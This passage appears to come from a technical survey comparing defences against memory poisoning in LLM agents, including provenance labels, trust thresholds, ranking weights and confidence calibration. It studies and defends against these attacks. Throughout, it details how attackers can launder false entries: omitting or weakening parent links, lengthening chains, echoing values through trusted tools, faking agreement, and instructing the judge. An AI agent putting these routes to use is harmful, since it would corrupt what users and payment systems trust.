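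The record of parents that let researchers trace MemClaw's 50 four-step chains shows where an entry came from, but it doesn't change what a caller may do with the entry. MemLineage uses such a record to set the trust label. It works as follows:

1. **Sign the entry.** The writer's software signs every field, including the label and the list of parents. Anyone who later changes the label from external to trusted invalidates the signature.
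2. **Add it to a log.** The store keeps an append-only log with a hash of each entry. Deleting an entry adds a deletion marker and leaves the original record in place, so an attacker can't quietly remove evidence.
3. **Link it to its parents.** Every entry in the model's context at the time of writing counts as a possible parent. If the agent names none, the software uses the results of its latest search.
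4. **Weight each link.** A number from 0 to 1 estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry.
5. **Pass on the label.** The new entry takes the least safe label among the parents whose links are strong enough.
6. **Check it on reading.** The store verifies the signature and the log record, then attaches the label to the text. A gate outside the model can refuse a sensitive action that relies on an untrusted entry.

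MemLineage numbers its labels so that a higher number is less safe: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material, and 3 for external. If w(p, c) is the weight of the link from parent p to new entry c, and τ is the threshold, the rule in step 5 is:

label(c) = highest label(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose the web page has label 3, its link to the sub-agent's note has a weight of 0.9, and the note's link to the orchestrator's summary has a weight of 0.63. Both weights exceed the threshold of 0.30, so the note gets label 3 from the page and the summary gets it from the note. The gate can then stop the payment.

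Ouyang and Hou prove that this holds for any chain. If an entry has label 2 or 3 and every link after it is above the threshold, the last entry also has label 2 or 3. The proof goes one link at a time. A strong link passes on at least the parent's label, so the label can't become safer along the chain unless at least one link is weak.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This carries the label along a chain of any length at any threshold below 1, but it also marks entries that an untrusted page barely influenced. A second model can instead judge each parent's influence, but this requires an extra model call for each write. MemLineage also defines a method based on the model's internal attention values, but most commercial models don't give access to these, and Ouyang and Hou leave testing the method to later work.

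### A higher threshold gives weaker protection

Raising the threshold makes MemLineage less protective, because only links with weights above it carry the untrusted label. At 0, every link with a positive weight carries the label, while at 1 none does, since a weight can't exceed 1.

To show the effect of longer chains, Ouyang and Hou use a scripted judge whose scores fall at each step. The Kth link has this weight:

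0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The rule compares each link's weight with the threshold separately and doesn't multiply the weights together. Because the weights fall along the chain, whether the label reaches the end depends on the last link.

| Steps in the chain | Weight of the last link | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
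| 2 | 0.630 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Label kept | Label kept | **Label lost** |
| 4 | 0.309 | Label kept | Label kept | **Label lost** |
| 5 | 0.216 | Label kept | **Label lost** | **Label lost** |

For chains of up to five steps, the paper recommends a threshold of 0.10, although the formula suggests that anything below about 0.216 would work for these weights. The recommendation is lower because 0.10 is the highest setting the researchers tested at which the label reaches the fifth step. The next setting in their results table is 0.30, where it doesn't. Similarly, they recommend 0.30 for three steps, where the formula would allow anything below 0.441. They didn't test four steps, so that row comes from the formula alone.

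A threshold of 0.30 blocks the warning label at five steps, and the attack gets through. The paper describes this as blocking the chain, which is easy to misread as a success for the defence.

A real judge won't follow the script exactly, so it is safer to stay well below the calculated limit. A developer can avoid the problem altogether by giving every link a weight of 1.

### MemLineage's attack tests

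The main test ran three scripted attacks against three set-ups. In the first, the planted entry had no key that the store recognised. In the second, it arrived by a legitimate route and carried the agent's own signature. In the third, the attacker planted only raw material on an outside page, and the agent's summary made it harmful.

| Set-up | Entry with an unknown key | Entry signed by the agent | Harmful summary |
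|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Each cell is a fixed outcome from a script, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice. Every link in this test also had a weight of 1, which avoids the threshold problem.

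The researchers repeated the two-session test with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful tool call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither model made the call with MemLineage, but with so few trials their true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%, respectively. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, even without a defence.

Without MemLineage, the attack succeeded in one of six banking cases from AgentDojo. When the researchers made the agent trust whatever its tools returned, the attack succeeded in all six, and adding MemLineage's gate reduced this to none. AgentDojo has no lasting memory and the researchers supplied the trust labels, so these cases test the gate more than the links between entries.

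MemLineage allowed more legitimate work than two blunter approaches, which the researchers imitated in their own software. The first withheld all memory, which stopped the three attacks but also made four legitimate tasks fail. MemLineage allowed all four. The second refused every sensitive action if the context contained any untrusted text, so it allowed none of the legitimate actions in 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Checking the source of each value separately, as MemLineage's gate can, allowed nine of those actions and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. Checking eight retrieved entries took less than a millisecond.

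### Where the chain can break

If MemLineage finds no parent above the threshold, it labels the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou show three ways an attacker could exploit this:

- **Leave out the parent.** The agent writes the entry without naming the untrusted source, and no recent search reveals it. The harmful action goes ahead.
- **Weaken the link.** The attacker surrounds the claim with trusted material until its source seems unimportant. With a threshold of 0.30, a link of 0.20 let the attack through and a link of 0.50 stopped it.
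- **Lengthen the chain.** After five summaries, the last link in their example is down to 0.216, which is also too weak for a threshold of 0.30.

An attacker might also influence the judge directly, since the judge has to read the attacker's text to score it. MemLineage passes that text as quoted data and tells the judge not to obey it. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Stricter settings blocked all three attacks in the researchers' tests. Lowering the threshold stopped the weak-link and long-chain attacks without affecting any of the four legitimate tasks. Stopping the missing-parent attack required refusing any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded parents. This also blocked one legitimate task, which relied on an instruction to send an email that had no parents because the user had saved it directly.

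### Louck's argument for fixing authority at writing

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a defence shouldn't base an entry's authority on its text or its derivation record, because an attacker can manipulate both. There are three ways to do it:

- **Summarising.** The agent restates a web page in its own words, and the link to the page disappears.
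- **Echoing through a trusted tool.** The orchestrator sends the false account number to a tool that formats supplier records. The tool returns the same number, which now seems to come from a trusted source.
- **Faking agreement.** The attacker puts the number on several websites, so that several entries appear to confirm it.

Louck calls a defence malleable if these steps can raise an entry's label without approval from anyone trusted. Let D(x) be the label that the defence gives entry x, and let t be any sequence of the three steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t:

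D(t(x)) > D(x)

Louck then uses a program to check every possible state of a small model memory with three entries and up to two sessions. Defences based on text or derivation links always left a route to a harmful action, and the program found one in which an untrusted claim is saved, paraphrased and then acted on. The memory was also unsafe without a record of origin made at the time of writing. When that record was combined with strict rules for raising a label, all 3,270 reachable states were safe. A further argument extends the safety result to larger memories, but part of it was done by hand, so the full result doesn't yet have a machine-checked proof.

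In Louck's design, TMA-NM, software outside the model sets each entry's authority when it arrives, based on the channel it came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, while the agent's own entries may only inform it. Untrusted entries have no authority to act, though an answer may still mention them along with their source. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, including a tool's output when untrusted text was part of its input, so text can't become trusted by passing through a tool. An untrusted value can justify an action only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action.

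Across eight models, Louck compared the design with simplified versions of other defences:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the text seems | 0% | 68% |
| Following derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking trust within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that had enough support. It worked with Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites entries as it stores them, because TMA-NM keeps its labels in a separate record. In the test with Mem0, attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without protection and in none of 96 with it. In another test, removing the origin labels brought attacks back to the unprotected rate. Removing the tamper-evident log did not affect attacks, since the log is for later inspection.

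### Does Louck's result refute MemLineage?

The result shows that MemLineage's default is dangerous, but not that MemLineage would have failed 47% of the time. Louck's version of link-following is a simple rule in the style of MemLineage, and Louck assumes that summarising removes the link. MemLineage's software records retrieved entries automatically, and it kept the link after the summary in the two-session test. Ouyang and Hou also found, as Louck did, that the attack succeeds when the link is missing.

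A smaller test on three models separates the two problems. When the link-following rule trusted entries with unclear origins, 78% of attacks through summaries succeeded. When it rejected those entries, none did, but it also refused every legitimate action that relied on one. Either way, 74% of attacks through a trusted tool succeeded. Echoes through a trusted tool are the stronger objection because a stricter default doesn't stop them and MemLineage's main tests didn't include them.

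TMA-NM also needs some information about derivation, because its software can't keep a summary untrusted without a record that an untrusted page went into it. Unlike MemLineage, it marks the result as untrusted whenever any untrusted material went in, without estimating how much influence that material had. MemLineage behaves in much the same way when every weight is set to 1. Louck accepts that a derivation system that ties authority to origin would be a form of TMA-NM.

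The design's published decision procedure refuses a value only if it can connect the value to an untrusted entry, so a missed input could presumably let an untrusted value through here too. In one set of tests, Louck identified these connections by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The tool rule also seems to consider only one call at a time. If an agent saved the false number in the consultant's accounting software in May, a lookup in June would have no untrusted input, and the number might come back as trusted.

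*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing design developed independently, is stricter. It treats all tool results and user-pasted text as untrusted, and summaries of untrusted text stay untrusted when an agent saves them. The model can't read such text until somebody approves it at a gate. The paper also points out that the session-only defence in Louck's comparison treats all retrieved memory as trusted, so its poor results don't apply to every system of that kind.

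Strict labelling can make a shared memory much less useful. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested TMA-NM on EHRAgent, the medical-records agent from the MEXTRA study, with an attacker who was one of the memory's users. TMA-NM stopped every attack but removed 70.4% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved. The defence that *SAFE-Mem* proposes also stopped every attack and removed only 2.0%. It let users read one another's entries but refused actions based on another user's authority. The comparison favours the paper's own defence, and Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. The result is still a reason for caution about using TMA-NM in a store that many people write to.

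Correct origin labels can also mislead if the record is incomplete. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) finds that labelling the origin of each message doesn't detect when software has repeated, moved or left out a user message. Suppose the consultant types "Pay Norwood Print" and then "Wait, the invoice is wrong". If a summary drops the second message, the instruction to pay is still correctly labelled as hers, even though she has since said to wait.

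### What each approach assumes

| | MemLineage | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|
| How it labels a summary | By the least safe parent with a strong enough link | By the least trusted input, however small its influence |
| What it does when no parent is recorded | Treats the entry as trusted, unless the developer chooses a stricter setting | Uses the label of the channel the entry came through |
| What has to be true | The software finds every important parent and weights it above the threshold | The software identifies every channel correctly and sees what goes into each summary and tool call |
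| Main risk | A false claim becomes trusted because a link is weak or missing | Useful material becomes untrusted, or a compromised tool passes as trusted |

Both also assume that attackers can't change the software that assigns the labels. MemLineage needs the writers' private keys to stay secret, and TMA-NM needs its supporting sources to be independent.

The consultant's store is small enough for the cautious version of either design. Her software can list everything in the context as a parent and give every link a weight of 1. It can label her typed messages as trusted and treat pasted text, web pages and email as untrusted. An agent's entry with no recorded parents should also be untrusted, but entries she types herself don't need recorded parents. This will mark more of her notes as untrusted than necessary, but agents can still use them for research and planning.

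The false account number would then stay untrusted through both summaries, while the number she dictated in March would be trusted. This is the right result as long as Norwood Print keeps the same bank. If Norwood Print changes banks and emails the new details, the correct number will be untrusted and the old one will still be trusted, assuming the store doesn't reject the new entry as a near-duplicate, as MemClaw sometimes did. The labels would accurately record where both numbers came from, but a billing agent that preferred the trusted one would pay the wrong account.

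## Setting confidence thresholds by caller and by action

To choose between Norwood Print's old and new account numbers, the billing agent needs more than trust labels. It needs an estimate of how likely each number is to be correct, and a threshold for acting on that estimate. Developers often run this estimate together with other properties of an entry. For the new account number, which arrived by email, the properties might look like this:

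| Property | Question | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | May this caller read the entry? | Yes, for the billing agent |
| Relevance | How closely does it match the query? | 0.95 |
| Trust label | Which channel did it come through? | Untrusted |
| Confidence | How likely is it to be true? | 0.70 |

The store filters entries by permission before ranking them, so a caller without permission never gets the entry. The other three properties are matters of degree and can be combined into a single score. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that multiplies an entry's retrieval score by a confidence value, which a model chose when it extracted the fact. With only those two factors, an entry with relevance 0.9 and confidence 0.6 scores 0.54, and so does one with relevance 0.6 and confidence 0.9. The first is a close match that may be wrong, and the second is probably true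 but about something else. A billing agent can't set a sensible threshold on this score, because any threshold that admits one entry also admits the other.

### Why callers need different thresholds

Suppose that using an entry brings a benefit B if it is true and a loss L if it is false, compared with leaving it alone. If p is the probability that the entry is true, the expected gain from using it is:

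pB − (1 − p)L

This is zero or more when:

p ≥ L / (L + B)

If B = 1 and L = 9, an unattended agent should use the entry only if its confidence is at least 9/10, or 0.90. If a person reads the result first and catches 80% of errors, only the remaining 20% cause a loss, so L falls to 1.8 and the threshold to 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64.

These numbers are an illustration and don't come from any measurement. The threshold depends heavily on how careful the reader is:

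| Share of errors the reader catches | Remaining loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (unattended agent) | 9 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The calculation assumes that catching an error takes no time or effort and that the reader never rejects a true entry. Neither assumption holds for a busy reader, so her threshold should differ somewhat from the calculated one.

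The action matters as much as the caller. Suppose the billing agent can avoid a £50 late fee by paying an invoice tonight. If the invoice is for £2,000 and the money would be lost if it went to the wrong account, the confidence threshold is 2,000/2,050, or about 0.98. With the same caller, entry and late fee, the threshold for a £40 invoice is 40/90, or about 0.44.

The store should therefore keep the confidence with the entry and let each caller's software apply its own threshold. A single threshold of 0.90 would hide the emailed account number from the consultant, who could have checked it with a phone call, while one of 0.64 would let the billing agent act on the number. At a confidence of 0.70, with B = 1 and L = 9, the agent would lose 2.0 on average each time it acted on such an entry.

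### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured which thresholds different types of caller need. The closest evidence comes from systems that let a small model handle easy cases and pass on the rest.

*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that a default threshold of 0.93, designed for chatbots, worked badly for agents. An agent's prompts contain long screen descriptions and lists of possible actions, which narrow the range of the small model's confidence scores, so the default rejected a whole group of correct answers. The paper proposes a threshold of at most 0.84 for easy actions and at least 0.88 for hard ones. But an action's difficulty doesn't determine how much harm a mistake would do. For example, typing an account number into a payment form is easy, but getting it wrong is expensive.

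A threshold can separate good decisions from doubtful ones if the confidence scores are informative. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a small model learned to play a game by copying a teacher model. With a threshold of 0.9, it would have handled 90.8% of 30,385 test situations alone and agreed with the teacher on 98.4% of those, compared with 96.1% overall. This implies only about 73% agreement on the situations below the threshold. The test was offline and came from a game, so it can't show what threshold suits a supplier's bank details.

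In other systems, the threshold barely matters. *MemTX* (2026), which checks entries before committing them to memory, varied its confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.8. Every safety measure stayed the same up to the default of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.3 had the same effect as removing the check, because no test record scored lower. Above 0.6, the system blocked too much in one of its two sets of tests, where the designers had given some records a confidence of exactly 0.6. A threshold may therefore work well on a benchmark only because it fits the scores the benchmark's designers chose.

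### MAP-Graph's trust score

MAP-Graph, the system from which Wang and colleagues removed the permission filter, varies its thresholds by the risk of the action. For each entry that a caller may read, it calculates:

path trust = source trust × path integrity × transformation factor × permission × verification × writer reliability

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the orchestrator summarised a letter from Norwood Print:

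| Factor | How MAP-Graph sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source trust | The lowest trust value among the entry's sources, or 0.80 if it has none on record | 0.90 |
| Path integrity | Starts at 1, then multiplies by 0.25 for an untrusted ancestor, 0.45 for a private one and 0.15 for a revoked one | 1 |
| Transformation factor | Starts at 1, then loses 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each rewriting step, down to a minimum of 0.35 | 0.87 |
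| Permission | 1 if the caller may read the entry, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Verification | Adds 0.05 to 1 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 | 1 |
| Writer reliability | 0.95 by default | 0.95 |

The product is 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.95, or about 0.744. MAP-Graph requires 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. The orchestrator could therefore tell the consultant the account number or put it in a draft, but the billing agent couldn't make a payment to that account.

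An untrusted ancestor multiplies the score by 0.25, reducing it to 0.186, which is below even the threshold for giving an answer. The real score could be lower, because source trust is the lowest value among the sources, and an untrusted web page would probably have a value below 0.90.

Before an action goes ahead, a gate applies four rules in order:

1. If the action is high-risk and any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, block it.
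2. If no supporting entry remains for a medium- or high-risk action, ask for verification or ask the user.
3. If a supporting entry has one of those ancestors or the caller lacks permission for it, block the action, remove the sensitive material or ask for verification, depending on the risk and the cause.
4. If the highest path trust among the supporting entries is below the threshold, remove material, verify or ask the user. Otherwise, allow the action.

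Under the first rule, a high score can't make up for an untrusted ancestor when an agent tries to send money. The rule should also stop the billing agent from paying at 2 a.m. if its search returns both account numbers for Norwood Print, since one of them came from a stranger's website. But a stranger could then block payments to Norwood Print by getting a single note about the company into the search results.

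The fourth rule uses the highest score, so one well-sourced entry can support an action even if the others are weak. The verification factor also raises scores easily. Three highly trusted ancestors would raise the example from 0.744 to 0.855, just above the high-risk threshold, and the formula doesn't account for whether those ancestors copied one another.

Wang and colleagues describe path trust as a fixed rule applied to metadata, with constants they chose rather than fitted to data. A score of 0.744 therefore doesn't mean that the entry has a 74.4% chance of being true, and a developer can't compare it with L/(L + B). If the score were a probability, a threshold of 0.85 would suit a loss about 5.7 times the benefit, so it would be far too lenient for the £2,000 invoice. The thresholds also don't depend on the caller. An ordinary action needs a score of 0.60 whether the consultant is about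 to read the result or nobody will read it.

### MAP-Graph's 2,700 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks, divided equally between office work, software engineering and research. Some tasks were harmless, while others involved poisoned entries, private entries, withdrawn permissions or actions of differing risk. In each task, four agents took one turn each, and the last proposed an action, which the test only simulated. The correct decision was to allow the action in 960 tasks and to intervene in some way in the other 1,740.

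There were seven baselines. One had no memory, one had a single shared store, and one gave each agent a separate store. Three more adapted the published designs Collaborative Memory, MemLineage and G-Memory, which organises past interactions as graphs. The seventh checked each entry's own metadata but didn't trace its ancestors.

| Method | Task success | Exact decision | Unsafe actions | Poisoned tasks that went ahead |
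|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.52% | 40.37% | 28.81% | 33.56% |
| One shared store | 67.30% | 40.93% | 28.37% | 30.89% |
| Separate stores | 69.15% | 41.63% | 25.59% | 30.00% |
| Adapted G-Memory | 66.00% | 37.63% | 29.19% | 33.56% |
| Adapted Collaborative Memory | 69.07% | 41.85% | 26.63% | 33.11% |
| Adapted MemLineage | 74.37% | 51.07% | 21.19% | 22.22% |
| Each entry's own metadata | 74.67% | 46.41% | 20.81% | 36.44% |
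| MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 72.70% | 1.52% | 0.00% |

Task success counts any safe intervention as correct, so a system that asks for verification when it should have blocked the action still succeeds. An exact decision has to match the right intervention. Of MAP-Graph's 737 inexact decisions, 601 were safe interventions of the wrong kind, 95 were unnecessary interventions, and 41 allowed an action that should not have gone ahead.

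All 41 came from the 450 tasks that tested actions of differing risk, so MAP-Graph let through 9.11% of that group. The thresholds matter most in this part of the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues identify them as the main remaining weakness. They didn't test other values, so there is no evidence that 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 are the best choices.

Removing parts of the system shows where its advantage comes from:

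| Version | Task success | Exact decision | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 72.70% | 1.52% |
| Without the trust score | 87.37% | 56.44% | 8.56% |
| Without the rules on untrusted, private or revoked ancestors | 70.67% | 43.15% | 25.41% |
| Without the gate | 69.44% | 42.63% | 27.00% |

Without its gate, MAP-Graph does about as well as the simple baselines, most of which have no gate either. Much of the gap between them in the main comparison therefore comes from having a gate at all. The trust score still helps, but the fixed rules stopped every poisoned task even when the score was removed. A developer with limited time should build those rules first and fine-tune the score later.

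The advantage also varied with the model. On 540 sampled tasks with GLM-4-9B, the metadata baseline succeeded more often than MAP-Graph (88.89% against 86.30%) but took more unsafe actions. Each figure comes from a single run on tasks built from templates. The system cleared its memory after every task, so the benchmark doesn't show how trust scores behave in a store that accumulates entries for months.

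### False statements in Aegis

MAP-Graph also multiplies relevance by path trust to decide which entries an agent sees. Aegis adds the two instead, and its developer, Karunanidhi, found serious problems with the result.

The study used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question among about 50 earlier chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges that repeated it in the question's own wording. These 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the corpus. They were labelled "untrusted", and the genuine conversations were labelled "internal". Aegis retrieved 15 entries for each question, and another model answered from them.

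Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries filled a fifth of the retrieved context. The attack was weak by the standards of the field because the exchanges contained no hidden instructions and nobody tuned them against the search.

Aegis's content screening refused none of these entries, although it caught 83.2% of the indirect prompt injections in another test. The paper's abstract reports that rate together with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking text, but the detailed results give a false-alarm rate of 3.5% for the version that caught 83.2%. The 1.5% figure is for a version without the model-based classifier, and that version caught 62.0% of the injections.

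With screening no help, the defence depends on ranking. Aegis scores each entry as follows:

score = relevance weight × relevance + trust weight × trust value + other terms

An internal entry has a trust value of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks higher when its lead in relevance exceeds this margin:

margin = trust weight × 0.7 / relevance weight

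Aegis shipped with a relevance weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false entries copied the questions' wording, which gave them a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, well above the margin. Accuracy under attack was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for relevance and 0.35 for trust. The margin rose to 0.544, more than the attacker's lead, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. Karunanidhi also tested the new weights on two more corpora where the label didn't perfectly identify false entries. In the first, 18.7% of the corpus was harmless material labelled untrusted. In the second, the evidence needed to answer the questions was labelled untrusted, and there were no false entries.

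| Corpus | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with a trust weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false entries are untrusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False entries and some harmless ones are untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The needed evidence is untrusted, with no false entries | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The larger penalty helped in the second row because none of the harmless untrusted material contained the evidence. Ranking all untrusted material lower removed distractions as well as false entries, so Karunanidhi treats 70.0% as an upper limit on the benefit.

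The same penalty made the search in the third row fail. An untrusted entry loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, while relevance can contribute at most 0.45. If the other terms are equal, even a perfectly relevant untrusted entry ranks below any internal entry with a relevance above 0.456. Each question had about 250 entries to search, enough for trusted ones to fill all 15 places. The search didn't return the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions. Of the model's answers, 96.2% were abstentions, which are better than confident mistakes.

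Norwood Print's new bank details are like the evidence in the third row. They are correct, but because they came by email, a store with these weights might never show them to the consultant.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in a sum of this kind, because any weight large enough to resist a capable attacker would also exclude genuine untrusted material. The arithmetic supports this, but the study tested only two weights above zero, in one product with one embedding model. Even the higher weight didn't exclude all false entries, which still filled 8.8% of the retrieved context in the first corpus. The findings about Aegis's defaults are more credible because its developer had good reason to want better results.

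Multiplying relevance by path trust, as MAP-Graph does, doesn't obviously solve the problem. In the earlier example, an entry with clean ancestry had a path trust score of 0.744, and one with an untrusted ancestor had 0.186. Even if the second entry matched the query perfectly, it would rank below any clean entry with a relevance above 0.25. MAP-Graph returns five entries, so five loosely related notes could keep the one the agent needs out of the results.

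### Limiting the number of untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved context untrusted entries may fill, instead of lowering their scores. With 15 places, for example, a store might reserve two for the best untrusted entries and fill the other 13 with trusted ones. False untrusted entries could then take at most two places, however relevant they were, and genuine untrusted evidence would still have a chance of appearing.

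Nobody has built or tested this in Aegis, and choosing the limit would be difficult. The attack in the study needed three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have let in every false entry. With a limit of one, a false entry would compete with genuine evidence for a single place, and the attacker can copy the wording of the question. The limit also depends on correct labels, so it wouldn't help if an attacker had laundered the false entry.

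The strongest argument for keeping some untrusted entries is that agents do better when they can see a disagreement. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents that shared a store, then had a separate agent answer questions from the store alone. When the store held one false entry and no true one, the agent repeated the false claim in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. When the store also held a true entry, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 29%.

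This protection was weaker when false entries outnumbered the true one. With three or more false entries, the agent gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, although there were only 24 such cases. All the cases with both true and false entries came from scenarios in which an authoritative confirmation arrived later, so the result may not hold for other disputes.

An unattended agent benefits from seeing a disagreement only if its software does something about it. An agent that sees two account numbers and picks the more convincing one gains very little from seeing both.

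### Scoring agents by their past behaviour

Some systems judge the agent that wrote an entry by its record. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, gives each agent a reputation score and blocks it from writing or deleting when the score falls below 0.3. In the tests, the score was:

reputation = (2 + good evidence) / (3 + good evidence + bad evidence)

A new agent starts with a trust score of 2/3. Consistent writes count in its favour, and writes that contradict existing entries count against it. After 200 operations, well-behaved agents averaged 0.945, while an agent that had planted false content throughout scored 0.048.

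An agent that behaves well at first is harder to catch. In another test, an agent worked normally for 100 operations and reached a score of 0.902, then started adding contradictory content. By the end of the test, its score had fallen to 0.249, which is low enough to block it.

The results don't include how many false entries it saved before then. If good and bad operations add different fixed amounts of evidence, the published scores imply a block after about 75 bad writes. Elsewhere, the paper describes a different formula, in which agents start at 1.0 and each event counts for less as their history grows. Under that formula, an agent with 100 earlier events and a score of 1.0 could make about 84 contradictory writes before reaching 0.3, while the attacker in the consultant's case needs only one.

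Both estimates assume that the system detects every bad write. A false account number for a new supplier contradicts nothing in the store, so the system might even count it as a consistent write. Bhardwaj's test was a reasonable first one but an easy one, because it used synthetic agents whose bad behaviour produced the signals the system looks for.

Reputation also doesn't show whether a particular entry is correct, which is what the billing agent needs to establish. The research sub-agent is honest and its notes are usually right, so it would have an excellent score on the day it copied the wrong number from a website. SuperLocalMemory records the writer's score at the time of writing, so the false entry would carry that excellent score. The score doesn't yet affect search ranking, but a developer could use it as the writer reliability in MAP-Graph's formula. The path trust in the worked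 example would then be 0.706 if the writer's reputation were 0.902, and 0.195 if it were 0.249.

A reputation score is most useful for stopping a broken or hijacked agent, provided the agent does enough damage for the system to notice, but the score can't justify a payment.

### Why a stated confidence isn't evidence

The research sub-agent could attach "confidence: 0.95" to its note about Norwood Print, but that score would come from the same model that mistook one printing firm for another. If the store accepted confidence scores from its callers, a web page could also include an instruction to record the account number with a confidence of 0.99.

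The wording of a memory entry can have the same effect as a confidence score. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested agents that decide whether to grant access to a system. Their memory contained a false entry saying that a fictional employee, Alice, was an administrator. When the entry was a flat statement, agents on all five models granted 81% of the requests. The figure was the same when the entry falsely cited a "system of record". When the entry said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, two Claude models granted none, and the other three models granted 24–40%. But on four of the five models, "reportedly" had the same effect as a flat statement.

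Memory software can remove the uncertainty from a statement before another agent reads it. Kwon tried five phrasings of a casual remark about Alice's promotion, and Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, turned every one into a definite fact. A store that kept the original words preserved the uncertainty.

This caused errors even without an attacker. In one test, Alice had been an administrator, but the agent never saw the later session that changed her role. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products updated the entry and the agent granted no requests.

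Kwon also tried several remedies:

- **A label saying "unverified".** It reduced the errors on some models and made no difference on others.
- **An instruction not to trust the entry.** It prevented wrong grants, but the agents then referred every decision to someone else, even when the entry was correct.
- **Keeping the original doubt.** Telling the extraction model to preserve it cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%.
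- **A second source.** With a staff directory to check against, agents on the three models tested made the right decision every time.

The directory was accurate by design, so the last result doesn't show what happens when both sources are wrong. The scenarios were small and constructed, and the percentages partly reflect the mix of requests. The pattern is still a good reason to ignore any confidence the writer supplies, whether as a number or through tone.

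Developers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it generates. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) averages the logarithms of these probabilities and rescales the result so that −3 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. A confidence of 0.90 therefore means an average of −0.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 74% per token. A confidence of 0.50 corresponds to about 22%.

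The paper acknowledges that such scores can be miscalibrated. They are especially misleading for copied facts. A model copying an account number from a web page can assign the next digit a probability near 1, but that probability is not evidence of whose account it is.

### When several entries agree

Agreement between entries should raise confidence only if the entries have separate sources. The stranger's account number now appears in both the sub-agent's note and the orchestrator's summary, but both entries come from the same web page.

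Software can't reliably tell from the text whether two matching claims are independent or one is a copy of the other. Li and colleagues tested a rule that merged near-identical claims and then required two supporting sources. The rule rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim, but when the copy was reworded, the agent relying on the store repeated the false claim in 68% of cases.

A rule based on source type did better overall. It accepted recent claims from authoritative sources if nothing contradicted them, and reduced false answers to 6–9%, compared with 32–47% when every claim entered the store. But false answers rose to 70% when the reworded copy was labelled as a document from an official register, so the store has to verify the source type itself.

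Knowing exactly who copied whom isn't enough to tell whether a claim is true, because two websites can make the same mistake without copying each other. When Li and colleagues tested one rule using the true history of every claim, it rejected all the copies, but it also accepted 95% of false claims with independent support, compared with 90% of true ones.

### Calibrating a confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the entries turn out to be true, so about 90% of entries scored 0.90 should be correct. The formula L/(L + B) gives the right threshold only if scores are calibrated. For an unattended agent with B = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.90. If only 70% of entries scored 0.90 are correct, the agent loses 2.0 on average for each one it uses, even though the score meets the threshold.

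To check calibration, a developer has to compare past scores with how often the entries were correct. The consultant could record the score of each supplier detail before she verifies it by phone. If 45 of 50 entries with a score of about 0.90 were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 79% to 96%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the billing agent would still lose money on average. She would need separate records for different kinds of entry, since scores that are well calibrated for delivery dates may not be for bank details.

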